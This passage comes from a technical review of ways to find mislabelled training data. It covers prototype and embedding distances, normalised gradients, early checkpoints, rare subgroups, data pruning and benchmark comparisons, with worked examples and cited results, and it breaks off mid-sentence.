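On text, the older scores were little better than guessing, with average AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.58. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on news articles with human labelling errors and on three other tasks with 40% symmetric noise. They fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the news articles only. Some of the tasks had only two classes, and 40% noise then leaves very little difference between the classes' prototypes. This can't fully explain the low scores, because the margin's AUROC in RoBERTa was only 0.576 on the news articles, which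 have four classes.

Memorisation also ruins the suggested corrections. In the fitted image networks, the closest other prototype belonged to the true class for only 0 to 8% of wrong labels. In every CIFAR-10 setting, this was worse than guessing at random among the other nine classes, which would be right 11% of the time. The formula for the push suggests that this happens because training drives the embedding hardest away from the other class with the largest $p_c$. That is the class the network would otherwise predict, which for a mislabelled image is usually the true one. Relabelling images by their nearest other prototype after long training would therefore replace most of the wrong labels with different wrong labels.

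### Why the gradient pattern keeps the signal

An example's gradient records how each weight in the network would have to change to fit its label better. For example $i$ with label $y$, it has the form

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_i(y) = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_\theta \varphi_i^y$$

where $\varphi_i^y$ is the network's output for $y$ minus a weighted average of its outputs for the other classes. As the network fits the label, $p_y$ approaches 1 and the whole gradient shrinks towards zero. This is why scores based on the size of the gradient fail along with the loss. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels the factor $1-p_y$ and leaves a pattern that shows where in the network the changes would occur.

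The gradient pattern depends on both the picture and its label. If a dog is labelled "cat", the pattern combines the network's activity for a dog with the corrections for the label "cat", so it matches neither ordinary cats nor ordinary dogs. Changing the label to "dog" makes it match the dogs. Li and colleagues compute the average pattern for each class, find the closest other class for each example, and recompute the example's pattern with that class as its label. They flag the example if the new label fits better. Their score is a kind of prototype margin that uses gradient patterns instead of embeddings.

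The normalisation is essential, raising the AUROC on the worst CIFAR-10N labels from 0.784 to 0.965. The proposed label was correct for 39 to 93% of mislabelled examples, depending on the setting, with a median of 73%. Scoring 5,000 images took 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics card. These results make the method the best choice among these scores for someone who has only a finished image network and its training data. For text, its AUROC of 0.723 is a clear improvement, but many errors are still mixed in with good examples.

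### Noisy training and unfamiliar images

Label noise may interfere less with finding images from outside the dataset. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of symmetric noise and tested them on images from six other datasets. Plots of the embeddings show clusters spreading out and mixing as noise increases, but the average AUROC for distance to near neighbours fell only from 0.931 at 10% noise to 0.884 at 50%. Mahalanobis distance scored much lower at both levels, 0.777 and 0.807, but did not decline.

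Al Azad and Ibrahim also propose a remedy that corrects the loss for label noise and encourages the embeddings to lie in a few shared directions. With 50% noise and a cut-off that accepts 95% of ordinary images, their method wrongly accepted 27.3% of the outside images, compared with 31.4% for the best rival.

The network had not been trained on any of these outside images. A zoo map labelled "cat" in the training set is harder to detect, because the network can memorise that label too and embed the map among the cat images.

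### Using an early checkpoint

The simplest way to avoid memorisation is to compute the embeddings before it happens. This requires a copy of the network saved early in training, or the means to train it again for a few epochs. Li and colleagues' results on the image data strongly support this approach. Even the plain training loss after two epochs had a higher AUROC than their gradient score on the final network in most of the settings where they compared them.

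Early in training, a network may not have learned the classes yet, so it may flag good examples. In the clean CIFAR-100 data, 9% of images had negative margins after two epochs. The problem was worse on Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web. After two epochs, the networks predicted only about 65% of the labels they were training on. The gradient test flagged 33–36% of the images, although only 19% had wrong labels, and fewer than half of the flags were correct.

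*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with the training loss, which is high early on both for wrong labels and for correct labels on difficult images.

Sometimes no point early in training works well. Li and colleagues also trained on 1,000 species of plants and animals, with 40% of labels moved to a related species. After two epochs the network already predicted 23% of the wrong labels, and its gradient score had an AUROC of only 0.756. The score improved to 0.852 by epoch 40, because learning to tell the species apart helped more than memorisation hurt. That result is for gradients, though, and the extra training would probably harm embeddings more.

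The right epoch also differs between networks. By epoch 10, the species network had fitted 99% of its wrong labels under symmetric noise, while the small networks in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* had barely begun to memorise.

Training accuracy is a better guide than the epoch number to when to take the embedding. At epoch 5, the small networks' accuracy on the given labels was 79% with 20% noise and 39% with 60% noise, almost exactly the share of labels that were correct. Accuracy above that share is a sign of memorisation. If the noise rate is unknown, a useful warning sign is training accuracy that rises well above accuracy on held-out examples with labels from the same source.

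### Averaging distances over training

Another option is to record the distance at every epoch and use the whole history. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *DYGEN*, did this for language models. In more than 1,500 fine-tuning trials, they consistently saw mislabelled texts start near the cluster of their true class and drift towards the cluster of their given label. They recompute the prototypes at each epoch $e$, measure each example's Euclidean own-class distance $d_i^{(e)}$, and summarise it over $E$ epochs by its mean and standard deviation:

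$$\bar d_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} d_i^{(e)}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(d_i^{(e)}-\bar d_i\big)^2}$$

Mislabelled examples tend to have a higher mean and standard deviation of distance across epochs. The standard deviation is useful because it measures how much the distance changes during training. Suppose image B stays at a distance of 4.95 for two epochs and then drops to 0.72 for the remaining eight. Its mean distance is 1.6 and its standard deviation is 1.7. Image C, the correctly labelled cat with a long vector, stays at 4.03 throughout, so its mean is higher than B's but its standard deviation is zero.

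Long training dilutes both measures. If B moves from far to near after two epochs out of 40, its mean falls to 0.93 and its standard deviation to 0.92. It makes sense to stop recording distances soon after memorisation, or to give early epochs more weight. A correctly labelled example that the network learns late also moves from far to near, so it gets a high standard deviation too.

The full DyGen method feeds the embeddings from all epochs into a second model that estimates the true label, rather than applying a cut-off to these two numbers. Zhuang and colleagues expect the drift to appear unless systematic labelling errors outweigh the correct labels. If most foxes in a dataset have the label "dog", for instance, the network will learn that as a normal pattern, and the embeddings of the mislabelled foxes should start near those of the dogs.

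*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) applies the same idea to labels written by a language model. It sets aside a share of the most suspicious examples equal to the estimated error rate, so it flags too many or too few if the estimate is poor. The method is also risky for these labels because one model may make the same mistake every time.

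Results for other scores suggest that averaging adds some stability. *LiLAW* (2025) tested several on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. The "area under the margin", which averages the gap between the network's output for the given label and its highest other output, had an AUROC of 0.968 at epoch 3 and 0.964 at epoch 10. Over the same epochs, Data-IQ, another score based on training behaviour, fell from 0.936 to 0.835. However, ten epochs is a short test, and neither score uses embeddings.

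### Taking the embedding from an earlier layer

If only the final network is available, a layer further from the output may have kept more of the original signal. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) found that memorisation occurs mainly in the deeper layers. Resetting the last few layers to their weights from earlier epochs restored the network's accuracy on new data. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) tested features from different depths on a new task. After memorisation, only features from the last block had deteriorated, except with 80% uniform noise, which damaged the features from every block. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* cites similar evidence as a reason to use embeddings instead of the network's predictions.

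*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) presents evidence that memorisation is not confined to particular layers. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, switching off fewer than ten neurons was enough to change the prediction for more than 90% of memorised examples. Those neurons were spread across the layers much like the neurons that mattered most for correctly labelled examples. Both findings can be true, because small changes in many layers add up as an image passes through the network, so the final embedding can move furthest even if no single layer is responsible.

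Li and colleagues' gradient score also improved when it used earlier layers. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, its AUROC was 0.618 using only the final classifying layer, 0.919 with the last block of the network, 0.965 with the last four blocks, and 0.966 with all 12.

This is indirect evidence for prototype distances, because it comes from gradients and from performance on other tasks. Earlier layers also separate the classes less cleanly, because they respond more to texture and colour than to whole objects. When there is no early checkpoint, it seems worth trying an embedding from a block or two earlier in the network, but the first layers would probably separate the classes too poorly to be an improvement.

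### Embeddings learned without the doubtful labels

A network can't memorise labels that played no part in its training. One option is self-supervised learning, which trains on the same examples but ignores their labels. Another is to use an encoder already trained on other data, without training it further. Bad labels can still shift the prototypes with either option, but they can't affect the embeddings.

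Both approaches depend on the embeddings separating the classes. Suppose two classes of equal size and spread have prototypes two standard deviations apart. About 16% of correctly labelled examples will lie closer to the wrong prototype, so if 3% of the labels are wrong, only about 14% of the examples with negative margins are mislabelled. If the prototypes are five standard deviations apart, under 1% of correctly labelled examples lie closer to the wrong one.

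Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SEI-SHIELD*, ran into this problem when identifying radio transmitters by tiny imperfections in their signals. They trained an encoder without labels, then discarded each recording if fewer than 40% of its 20 nearest neighbours had the same label. One dataset, of 16 transmitters, had no wrong labels, so every discard was a mistake. A classifier trained on the remaining recordings was 64.9% accurate, compared with 99.7% for one trained on everything. The encoder had evidently placed many recordings among those of other transmitters. On a second dataset, of four transmitters, two of the classes still overlapped in a plot of the embeddings.

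Zhang and colleagues add a step that restores a discarded recording if a simple classifier agrees with its label with high confidence, or with moderate confidence when the recording is also close to the class prototype. This raised accuracy on the clean 16-transmitter data to 97.2%. With 30% wrong labels, the full method reached 91.3%, compared with 77.2% for ordinary training. But with only four transmitters and 60% wrong labels, the extra step lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 78.6%. When there are few classes, the classifier will often agree with a wrong label by chance.

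Outside encoders take less work, but they vary in quality. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) compared several in a method for correcting labels. On satellite images, CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, gave a lower error rate than all the others, including DINO and SigLIP. The choice of encoder made less difference on news articles, which had only moderate noise.

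A small model fine-tuned on the noisy task can give more useful embeddings than a larger general-purpose model. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) looked for wrong labels in short texts by comparing their embeddings with those of an auxiliary set. Detection was more accurate with embeddings from BERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the noisy labels, than with embeddings from three Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning adapts embeddings to the differences that matter for the task, and in this case that evidently outweighed the harm from the wrong labels. But with 5% noise, the BERT version's detection accuracy was 85.3% for random errors and only 47.6% for concentrated ones.

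Pretraining can help even if the network is then trained on the doubtful labels. ALED lost much or all of its lead over confident learning when its networks were trained from scratch. A reasonable first choice is therefore to use the embedding from a pretrained network that has been briefly fine-tuned on the task, and to check the results against those from a separate frozen encoder.

The best encoder for finding label errors may not be the best final model. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) trained networks to outline regions in aerial and satellite images. Label errors reduced accuracy less when the pretrained encoder stayed fixed than when it was fine-tuned. On one of the main datasets, though, the fixed versions still scored 0.8 to 3.2 points below the fine-tuned ones because their accuracy was lower to begin with.

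## Is a distant example wrong, or only rare or difficult?

A good embedding places dogs mislabelled "cat" far from the real cats, but it can also place some real cats far from the average cat. If a tenth of a class looks different from the rest, the prototype lies near the majority, so a distance score flags the minority. The opposite mistake happens when classes are similar, because a lynx mislabelled "cat" may lie too close to the cats to be flagged.

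Suppose a dataset has 900 ordinary cats centred at (4, 0) and 100 light-coloured cats centred at (4, −5). Their shared prototype is (4, −0.5). Lynxes have their prototype at (6, 2) and dogs at (0, 4). These are the scores at the centre of each group:

| Group, all labelled "cat" | Distance to one prototype | Margin with one prototype | Distance to the nearer of two prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cats | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0 |
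| Light-coloured cats | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Mislabelled lynxes | 3.2 | −3.2 | 2.8 |
| Mislabelled dogs | 6.0 | −6.0 | 5.7 |

With one prototype, any cut-off low enough to catch the lynxes also flags all the light-coloured cats. If the class contains 30 mislabelled lynxes and no dogs, and the groups are tight, someone who checks the 100 most distant images will find no errors. Giving each group of cats its own prototype solves the problem.

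The prototype margin does not mark the light-coloured cats as mislabelled either, because they are even further from the other classes than from the cat prototype. But that depends on where the small group lies. If it were centred at (0, 1), it would be 3.7 from the cat prototype and 3.0 from the dog prototype, and the margin would mark every light-coloured cat as a dog.

Robust estimates of the mean and covariance undo masking, so any small group far from the rest of its class stands out more. This helps find dogs mislabelled as cats, but it also makes correctly labelled light-coloured cats more likely to be mistaken for errors. Distance from the majority doesn't distinguish the two groups, so telling them apart requires other information.

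### Rare groups and similar classes in real data

The light-coloured cats come from a real dataset. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi, 2019) describes a way to find small groups hidden inside large classes. The method counts how often each neuron in the layer before the output fires for each class during training. An image scores low if it activates few of the neurons that usually fire for its predicted class. Like a prototype distance, this score measures how much an image differs from the norm for a class.

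In one study, nine small groups of volunteers compared the 25 lowest-scoring and 25 highest-scoring test images of a class and described what set the low-scoring images apart. Eight groups mentioned a closed, triangular top for handwritten fours, six mentioned a horizontal bar for sevens, and six mentioned light colouring for cats. In the training data, 6% of fours had a triangular top and 13% of sevens had a bar. An estimated 9% of cats were light-coloured.

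Networks do worse on such images. The digit classifier got 0.9% of all test images wrong but 11.2% of those with unusually low scores. For cats and dogs, the error rates were 10.5% overall and 20.5% for low-scoring images. Paterson and colleagues propose adding more images of the rare kind rather than removing them.

Li and colleagues' gradient test missed more labelling errors when the wrong class was similar to the true one. They found that 35% of the wrong human labels in CIFAR-100N name a class in the same broad category as the true one, such as one kind of tree for another. The test caught 28% of these errors, compared with 54% of errors between categories. On 1,000 species of plants and animals, it caught 97% of the errors when the wrong label was a random species, but 49% when it was a related species. Prototype scores probably show the same pattern, because similar classes have prototypes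 close together.

### Several prototypes per class

Han, Luo and Wang (2019), in *Deep Self-Learning From Noisy Labels*, argue that one prototype can't represent a varied class. They choose several real images from each class as prototypes and use them to correct labels during training:

1. Sample 1,280 images that carry the label and compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
2. Give each image a density score, which is high if many of the others are similar to it.
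3. Choose the densest images as prototypes, skipping any that are nearly identical to a denser one.
4. Compute each training image's average cosine similarity to the prototypes of every class, and take the class with the highest average as its corrected label.
5. Train on the original and corrected labels together, then repeat.

On Clothing1M, eight prototypes per class raised label accuracy from 61.7% to 77.4% by the end of training. The classifier's test accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.5%. Using two prototypes instead of one gained 2.04 percentage points.

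However, that gain says little about whether classes have several clusters, because of the averaging in step 4. If $\hat z$ is an image's embedding rescaled to length one, and $\hat p_{c1}, \dots, \hat p_{cK}$ are the rescaled prototypes of class $c$, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat z \cdot \hat p_{ck} = \hat z \cdot \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_{ck}\right)$$

The right-hand side compares the image with the mean of the prototypes, so a class with two clusters still gets one reference vector, pointing somewhere between them. The experiment therefore compared using one image as the prototype with using the average of two, and an average is more reliable. Keeping the clusters separate requires using the nearest prototype instead. Han and colleagues preferred the average because a difficult image can be almost equally close to prototypes of several classes.

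If a class has separate prototypes for its subgroups, a cluster of mislabelled examples can get one too. The density rule in step 2 relies on wrong labels being isolated, which they are not if a shop has uploaded hundreds of near-identical photographs with the same wrong label. Suppose the class in the cat example contains 800 ordinary cats, 100 light-coloured cats and 100 mislabelled dogs. The k-means algorithm places a given number of prototypes to minimise the total squared distance from each example to its nearest prototype. With tight groups and two prototypes, the best solution puts one prototype on the dogs and uses the other for both kinds of cat. The dogs then have a distance of zero, while the light-coloured cats are still 4.4 away from their prototype.

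When each class has several prototypes, comparing them across classes helps. If a "cat" prototype coincides with a "dog" prototype, the images around it are worth checking. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-100 with six prototypes per class and found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes that nearly coincided, including some for leopards and tigers. They attribute these collisions to the fixed number of prototypes. In a dataset with noisy labels, a collision could also mean that a batch of images from one class has been labelled as the other.

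Peng and colleagues choose the number of prototypes for each class with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises extra parameters. They use it to recognise unfamiliar test images, but the BIC may be too strict to give small groups in training data their own prototypes. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian mixture with a separate variance for each coordinate, one more prototype adds 1,537 parameters. For a class of 500 images, this improves the BIC only if the log-likelihood rises by more than about 4,780. A group that contains 10% of the images and lies five standard deviations from the rest along one coordinate raises it by only about 130. Real groups often differ in many coordinates, which makes the rise larger, and reducing the data to ten dimensions lowers the required rise to about 65.

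### Class-by-class distances for rare classes

Sometimes a whole class is rare. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise* that the training loss is then a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Networks learn common classes first and tend to mistake rare ones for them, so a correctly labelled image from a rare class has a high loss, as a mislabelled image does. A single cut-off on the loss therefore discards much of the rare class.

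Their method, RoLT, compares distances only within a class. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the distances of each class's images from their prototype and flags an image if the curve with the higher mean fits it better. It then recomputes the prototype from the unflagged images and makes a new selection. These are the average AUROCs of the distance on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class is 100 times the size of its smallest:

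| Wrong labels | Classes with over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.920 | 0.874 | 0.736 |

The distance is useful even in the smallest classes, but it is least accurate there, as one would expect, since the average of 15 embeddings, half of them mislabelled, makes a poor prototype. Wei and colleagues support their criticism of the training loss with plots, and give no comparable AUROCs for it.

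Replacing the loss-based selection in DivideMix with class-by-class distances gives a better comparison. On CIFAR-10 with a 100-to-1 class imbalance and 40% asymmetric noise, the change raised the best test accuracy from 59.6% to 65.6%. With equal class sizes, the two versions were about equally accurate, which supports the argument that loss-based selection fails because of the imbalance.

Even so, the rarest classes remained very hard to recognise. On the imbalanced CIFAR-100 with 50% wrong labels, accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images was 0.04% with ordinary training, 1.7% with RoLT, and 6.2% with RoLT plus extra weight on rare classes.

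RoLT also flags good images in clean data, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because it always fits two curves whether or not there are two kinds of example. If a class has a small subgroup and no errors, the second curve may describe the subgroup.

*Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) argues that an example can score well compared with others in its labelled class and still fit another class better. The paper keeps an example only if it scores higher for its labelled class than for any other, which is a form of margin. The two tests complement each other because the margin avoids rejecting a subgroup just for being far from every class, while comparing distances within a class allows for some classes being more varied than others.

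### Comparing examples with their neighbours

Replacing the class mean with a local reference group can also protect subgroups. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification* (2026) describes TopoFilter, which is based on the assumption that clean examples form dense, connected groups in the embedding space. It treats isolated examples as noisy, then removes examples that have too many neighbours with other labels. The light-coloured cats would pass because they are close together and all have the label "cat". A dense batch of images with the same wrong label would also pass if few correctly labelled images of that kind are nearby.

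Small neighbourhoods are also more vulnerable to label noise than class means are. Li and colleagues tested a rule that flags an image when most of its ten nearest neighbours have a different label. On CIFAR-10 after two epochs, with 58.4% of the labels wrong, the rule flagged 84.9% of the images, while the prototype margin flagged 59.7%. At that noise level, only about four of a typical image's ten neighbours have the correct label, so the rule often flags correctly labelled images. Each class mean averages over about 500 images, so the effects of the wrong labels largely cancel out.

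### Telling difficult examples from wrong labels

Gradients during training may help distinguish some atypical examples from mislabelled ones. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, compared correctly labelled images far from their class mean with typical images whose labels they had flipped. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the distant images shrank once the network had learned those images, but the gradients of the mislabelled images stayed large. A gradient that stays large is therefore better evidence of a wrong label than a large distance is.

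The test was easy, though. Kwag and colleagues used a small network to separate cars from trucks, and measured distance between raw pixels instead of embeddings. They made the distant images artificially, by pushing typical ones directly away from the other class. An image closer to the other class, such as a light-coloured cat that resembles a dog, is harder to learn, so its gradient may persist as well.

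The low average precision that *LiLAW* reports for one score is probably a calculation error, so it doesn't show that the score confuses difficult examples with wrong ones. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, the score had an AUROC of 0.972 but an average precision of only 0.309. The paper suggests that the score also ranks difficult, correctly labelled images highly. But when half the labels are wrong, an AUROC of 0.972 implies an average precision of about 0.9 or more. The lowest possible value is $1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.307$, which occurs when every wrong label ranks below every correct one. The reported figure is so close to this minimum that the ranking was probably reversed when average precision was computed.

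### Who loses when distant examples go

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering out suspicious examples could remove a minority class or group from the dataset. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe studied which classes suffer when people shrink a dataset, and a simple model in their paper, *DRoP* (2024), shows how cleaning can harm a class even when every label is correct. In the model, two equally common classes lie on a line, with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second, more varied class.

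Now suppose someone removes every example more than 1 away from its class mean. This discards 5% of the tight class and 32% of the varied class. The remaining examples separate perfectly at zero only because the difficult ones are gone, but a classifier trained on them still puts its threshold there. On new data, its error falls to 2.3% for the tight class but rises to 15.9% for the varied class, and the average error goes up.

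Vysogorets and colleagues also measured this kind of harm in real networks. One pruning method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples whose predicted probabilities fluctuate most during training. It arguably gave the best average accuracy in one of their CIFAR-100 experiments, but when it kept 10% of the data, it removed some classes entirely. The classes it cut most were generally those the network already classified poorly. Accuracy differed much less between classes when they set the number of examples to keep from each class by its error rate and picked those examples at random.

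Some groups do have more wrong labels. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) gives the example of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, in which African-American offenders are wrongly labelled high-risk more often than white offenders. Keeping every example from a group would preserve such errors. Its method corrects labels in an order that depends partly on how much each correction would equalise the rate of positive labels between groups. This makes the rates more equal, as expected from its design, but equal rates don't prove that individual labels are right.

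The most direct approach is to remove examples according to their effect on the group with the lowest accuracy. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) estimates how each training example changes that group's error on validation data and removes the most harmful ones. On a task of predicting age from photographs of celebrities, this improved the worst group's results more than balancing the group sizes did, and removed 2.4 times fewer examples. The harmful examples often formed coherent groups, so they may not be outliers. Filtering by distance from an example's own class prototype could miss them and remove harmless rare examples instead.

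### Data pruning often keeps the distant examples

Data pruning means shrinking a training set to save computation with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Many pruning methods keep the distant examples and discard those nearest the prototype. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) clustered ImageNet images using embeddings that a network had learned without labels, then ranked the images by cosine distance to the nearest cluster centre. Discarding the most typical 20% of the images caused almost no loss of accuracy. Ranking by distance to class means worked about as well.

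The most typical images were very similar to one another, so removing some made little difference. The most distant images looked like "idiosyncratic outliers", but most had correct labels because ImageNet is carefully curated. Pruning by any of the scores made class sizes less equal, which reduced accuracy, so Sorscher and colleagues limited the imbalance. After that, they found no large differences in how pruning affected individual classes in a preliminary check.

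Sorscher and colleagues also showed, in a mathematical model of a simple linear classifier, that keeping the difficult examples works best when data are plentiful and keeping the easy ones works best when data are scarce. With little data, a network first needs to learn what a class usually looks like. They found the same reversal in experiments on CIFAR-10. But they measured difficulty by the margin in their model and by prediction error early in training on CIFAR-10, not by prototype distance. The reversal probably applies to prototype distance too, but these experiments don't test that.

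*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) adapted the approach to language models. It removes near-duplicate web documents, groups the rest into clusters, and drops the documents closest to the cluster centres. Removing duplicates first matters because some clusters were almost entirely copies of the same text, such as automatically generated shoe adverts. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected quarter of the documents needed 20% fewer training steps to match one trained on randomly chosen text, and its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was 2% higher.

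However, the selected data made models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Tirumala and colleagues found that the web documents in their test data tended to lie close to the training documents, in the dense regions that the method had thinned out. Dropping typical examples therefore hurts a model that will be used mostly on typical inputs. The training documents also had no class labels, so a distant one could be junk but not mislabelled, and earlier filtering had already removed a lot of junk.

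*Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) describes a compromise called Moderate, which keeps the examples in each class whose distance from the centre is closest to the class median. This avoids near-duplicates and extreme outliers, but it doesn't protect rare groups. In the cat example, it would drop the light-coloured cats before most of the ordinary ones, because a group that makes up 10% of a class has little effect on the median distance.

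### Why the same score leads to opposite decisions

Whether to keep a distant example depends on how likely it is to be bad. Let $\pi$ be the share of bad examples among those beyond the cut-off, $h$ the harm of keeping a bad one, and $v$ the value of keeping a good one. Removing them all is worthwhile if

$$\pi h > (1-\pi)\,v$$

The same cut-off gives a much lower $\pi$ in clean data than in noisy data. For the earlier cut-off, which flags 90% of the bad examples and 5% of the good ones, $\pi$ was about 36% when 3% of the data were bad and 92% when 40% were. In the cleaner dataset, removing everything flagged would discard more good examples than bad ones. Pruning studies usually start with fairly clean data and cleaning studies with noisy data, so they can reach opposite conclusions from the same ranking and both be right.

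The same disagreement exists among training losses. Focal loss gives relatively more weight to examples that a network finds difficult, on the assumption that it can learn from them. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, reverse this on the assumption that such examples are probably mislabelled. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the given label, the two losses are

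$$\text{focal: } -(1-p)^\gamma \log p \qquad\qquad \text{blurry: } -p^\gamma \log p$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the blurry loss pushes the network away from any label it gives a probability below 37%. In tests with 10–40% random label errors, networks trained with this loss or a related one were better at finding wrong labels in nearly every comparison. But the network can also give a low probability to the correct label of a rare cat, and the blurry loss would then train it to misclassify that cat.

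The value $v$ also varies. One more ordinary cat adds little to a dataset that already has 900, but losing 100 light-coloured cats could leave the network unable to recognise them. Two groups at the same distance can also have very different shares of wrong labels. It therefore makes sense to cluster the flagged examples and look at a few from each cluster before deciding what to do with them, much as Paterson's volunteers did. In the cat example, a handful of images would show that the light-coloured cats should stay and the mislabelled dogs should be relabelled.

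## How do prototype scores compare with other ways of finding wrong labels?

Most tools for finding wrong labels use the classifier's output, an example's nearest neighbours or its similarity to the whole dataset, rather than class means. The largest recent benchmark of such tools does not include prototype scores, so the evidence on how they rank comes from a few smaller comparisons.

### Scores from the classifier's output

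The simplest alternative is the training loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. It needs almost no extra computation, because training computes it anyway. However, the loss doesn't depend on how the network divides the remaining probability. Suppose a network gives a picture labelled "cat" a 40% probability of being a cat, so that the loss is 0.92 however the other 60% is divided. The label is probably wrong if the network gives "dog" 55%, but if it spreads the 60% evenly over 60 other animals, "cat" is still by far its most probable class.

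The logit margin distinguishes them. Logits are the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities, and the margin is the logit of the given label minus the highest logit of any other class. It is a close relative of the prototype margin. With squared distances, an embedding $z$ with label $y$ and another class $c$ satisfy

$$\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2 - \lVert z-\mu_y\rVert^2 = \left(2\mu_y\cdot z - \lVert\mu_y\rVert^2\right) - \left(2\mu_c\cdot z - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2\right)$$

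The right-hand side is the logit margin of a linear classifier whose weights are twice the class means. Training a classifier doesn't restrict the weights in this way, so the classifier can rely on the directions that separate the classes best, which plain means can't do, but it can also fit wrong labels.

Averaging the logit margin over all epochs gives the "area under the margin", which is less sensitive to late memorisation. To set its cut-off, the method moves some examples into an invented extra class, where every label is wrong by construction, and uses their margins as a guide to what a mislabelled example looks like (Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher, 2026, *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*). The method needs records from the whole training run, so it can't be used with only the finished network.

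Confident learning avoids memorisation by using predictions from models that never trained on the example:

1. Split the data into parts, for instance four. Train a model on three of them and predict the fourth, then repeat until every example has a prediction.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
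3. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability exceeds their threshold. If the most probable of these differs from the label, count a suspected error for that pair of classes.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong for each pair, and flag about that many examples, starting with the most doubtful.

The thresholds allow for classes on which the model is generally unsure, and the counts show which classes people confuse. A prototype score contains neither kind of information, but computing the thresholds and counts takes several extra training runs.

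### Scores from other examples

Neighbour voting flags an example when most of its nearest neighbours have other labels. Like prototype scores, it needs only embeddings and labels, but unlike scoring against a single prototype, it can avoid flagging a tight subgroup such as the light-coloured cats.

Kröber and colleagues compared confident learning and the area under the margin with TopoFilter, the neighbour-based filter that keeps dense, connected groups. They used a ResNet-18 and two sets of aerial and satellite images, UCMerced and EuroSAT, with 10–70% of the labels wrong. Uneven errors were about as easy to find as uniform ones if spread over several classes, and harder if concentrated in a few. The hardest setting was EuroSAT with 70% concentrated noise, where TopoFilter did worst. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.5. The paper calls this decent, but flagging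 every image would have scored 0.82, since 70% of the labels were wrong.

### A benchmark of 17 settings

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares about two dozen scores based on classifier outputs in 17 settings. Ten settings use images, with artificial noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and real errors in CIFAR-10N, Clothing1M and Food-101N. The other seven use tables of numbers or categories with 20% symmetric noise.

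Their measure is the share of wrong labels that would remain if a person checked as many examples as there are wrong labels, starting with the most suspicious, and corrected every error found. Because the number of checks equals the number of errors, this is also the share of checked examples whose labels were already correct. Checking at random would leave 80% of the errors at 20% noise but only 50% at 50% noise, so results at different noise rates are not directly comparable.

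These are the percentages of wrong labels left in eight of the image settings. In the "paired" settings, all the mislabelled examples from a class have the same wrong label.

| Labels | Wrong | Final loss | Averaged logit margin | Margin of averaged probabilities | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, paired | 20% | 13.3 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
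| CIFAR-100, paired | 20% | 49.3 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 50% | 9.6 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10N, best human labels | 9% | 33.9 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst human labels | 40% | 15.8 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Clothing1M, web labels | 38% | 32.3 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| Food-101N, web labels | 19% | 43.8 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 44.5 |

The last column gives the best of four versions of confident learning that use predictions on unseen examples. The CIFAR results come from a small convolutional network, and the clothing and food results come from ResNets.

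Pickler and colleagues recommend the margin of averaged probabilities, a combination they propose themselves. It averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs to get $\bar p_c$ for each class $c$, then scores the example by

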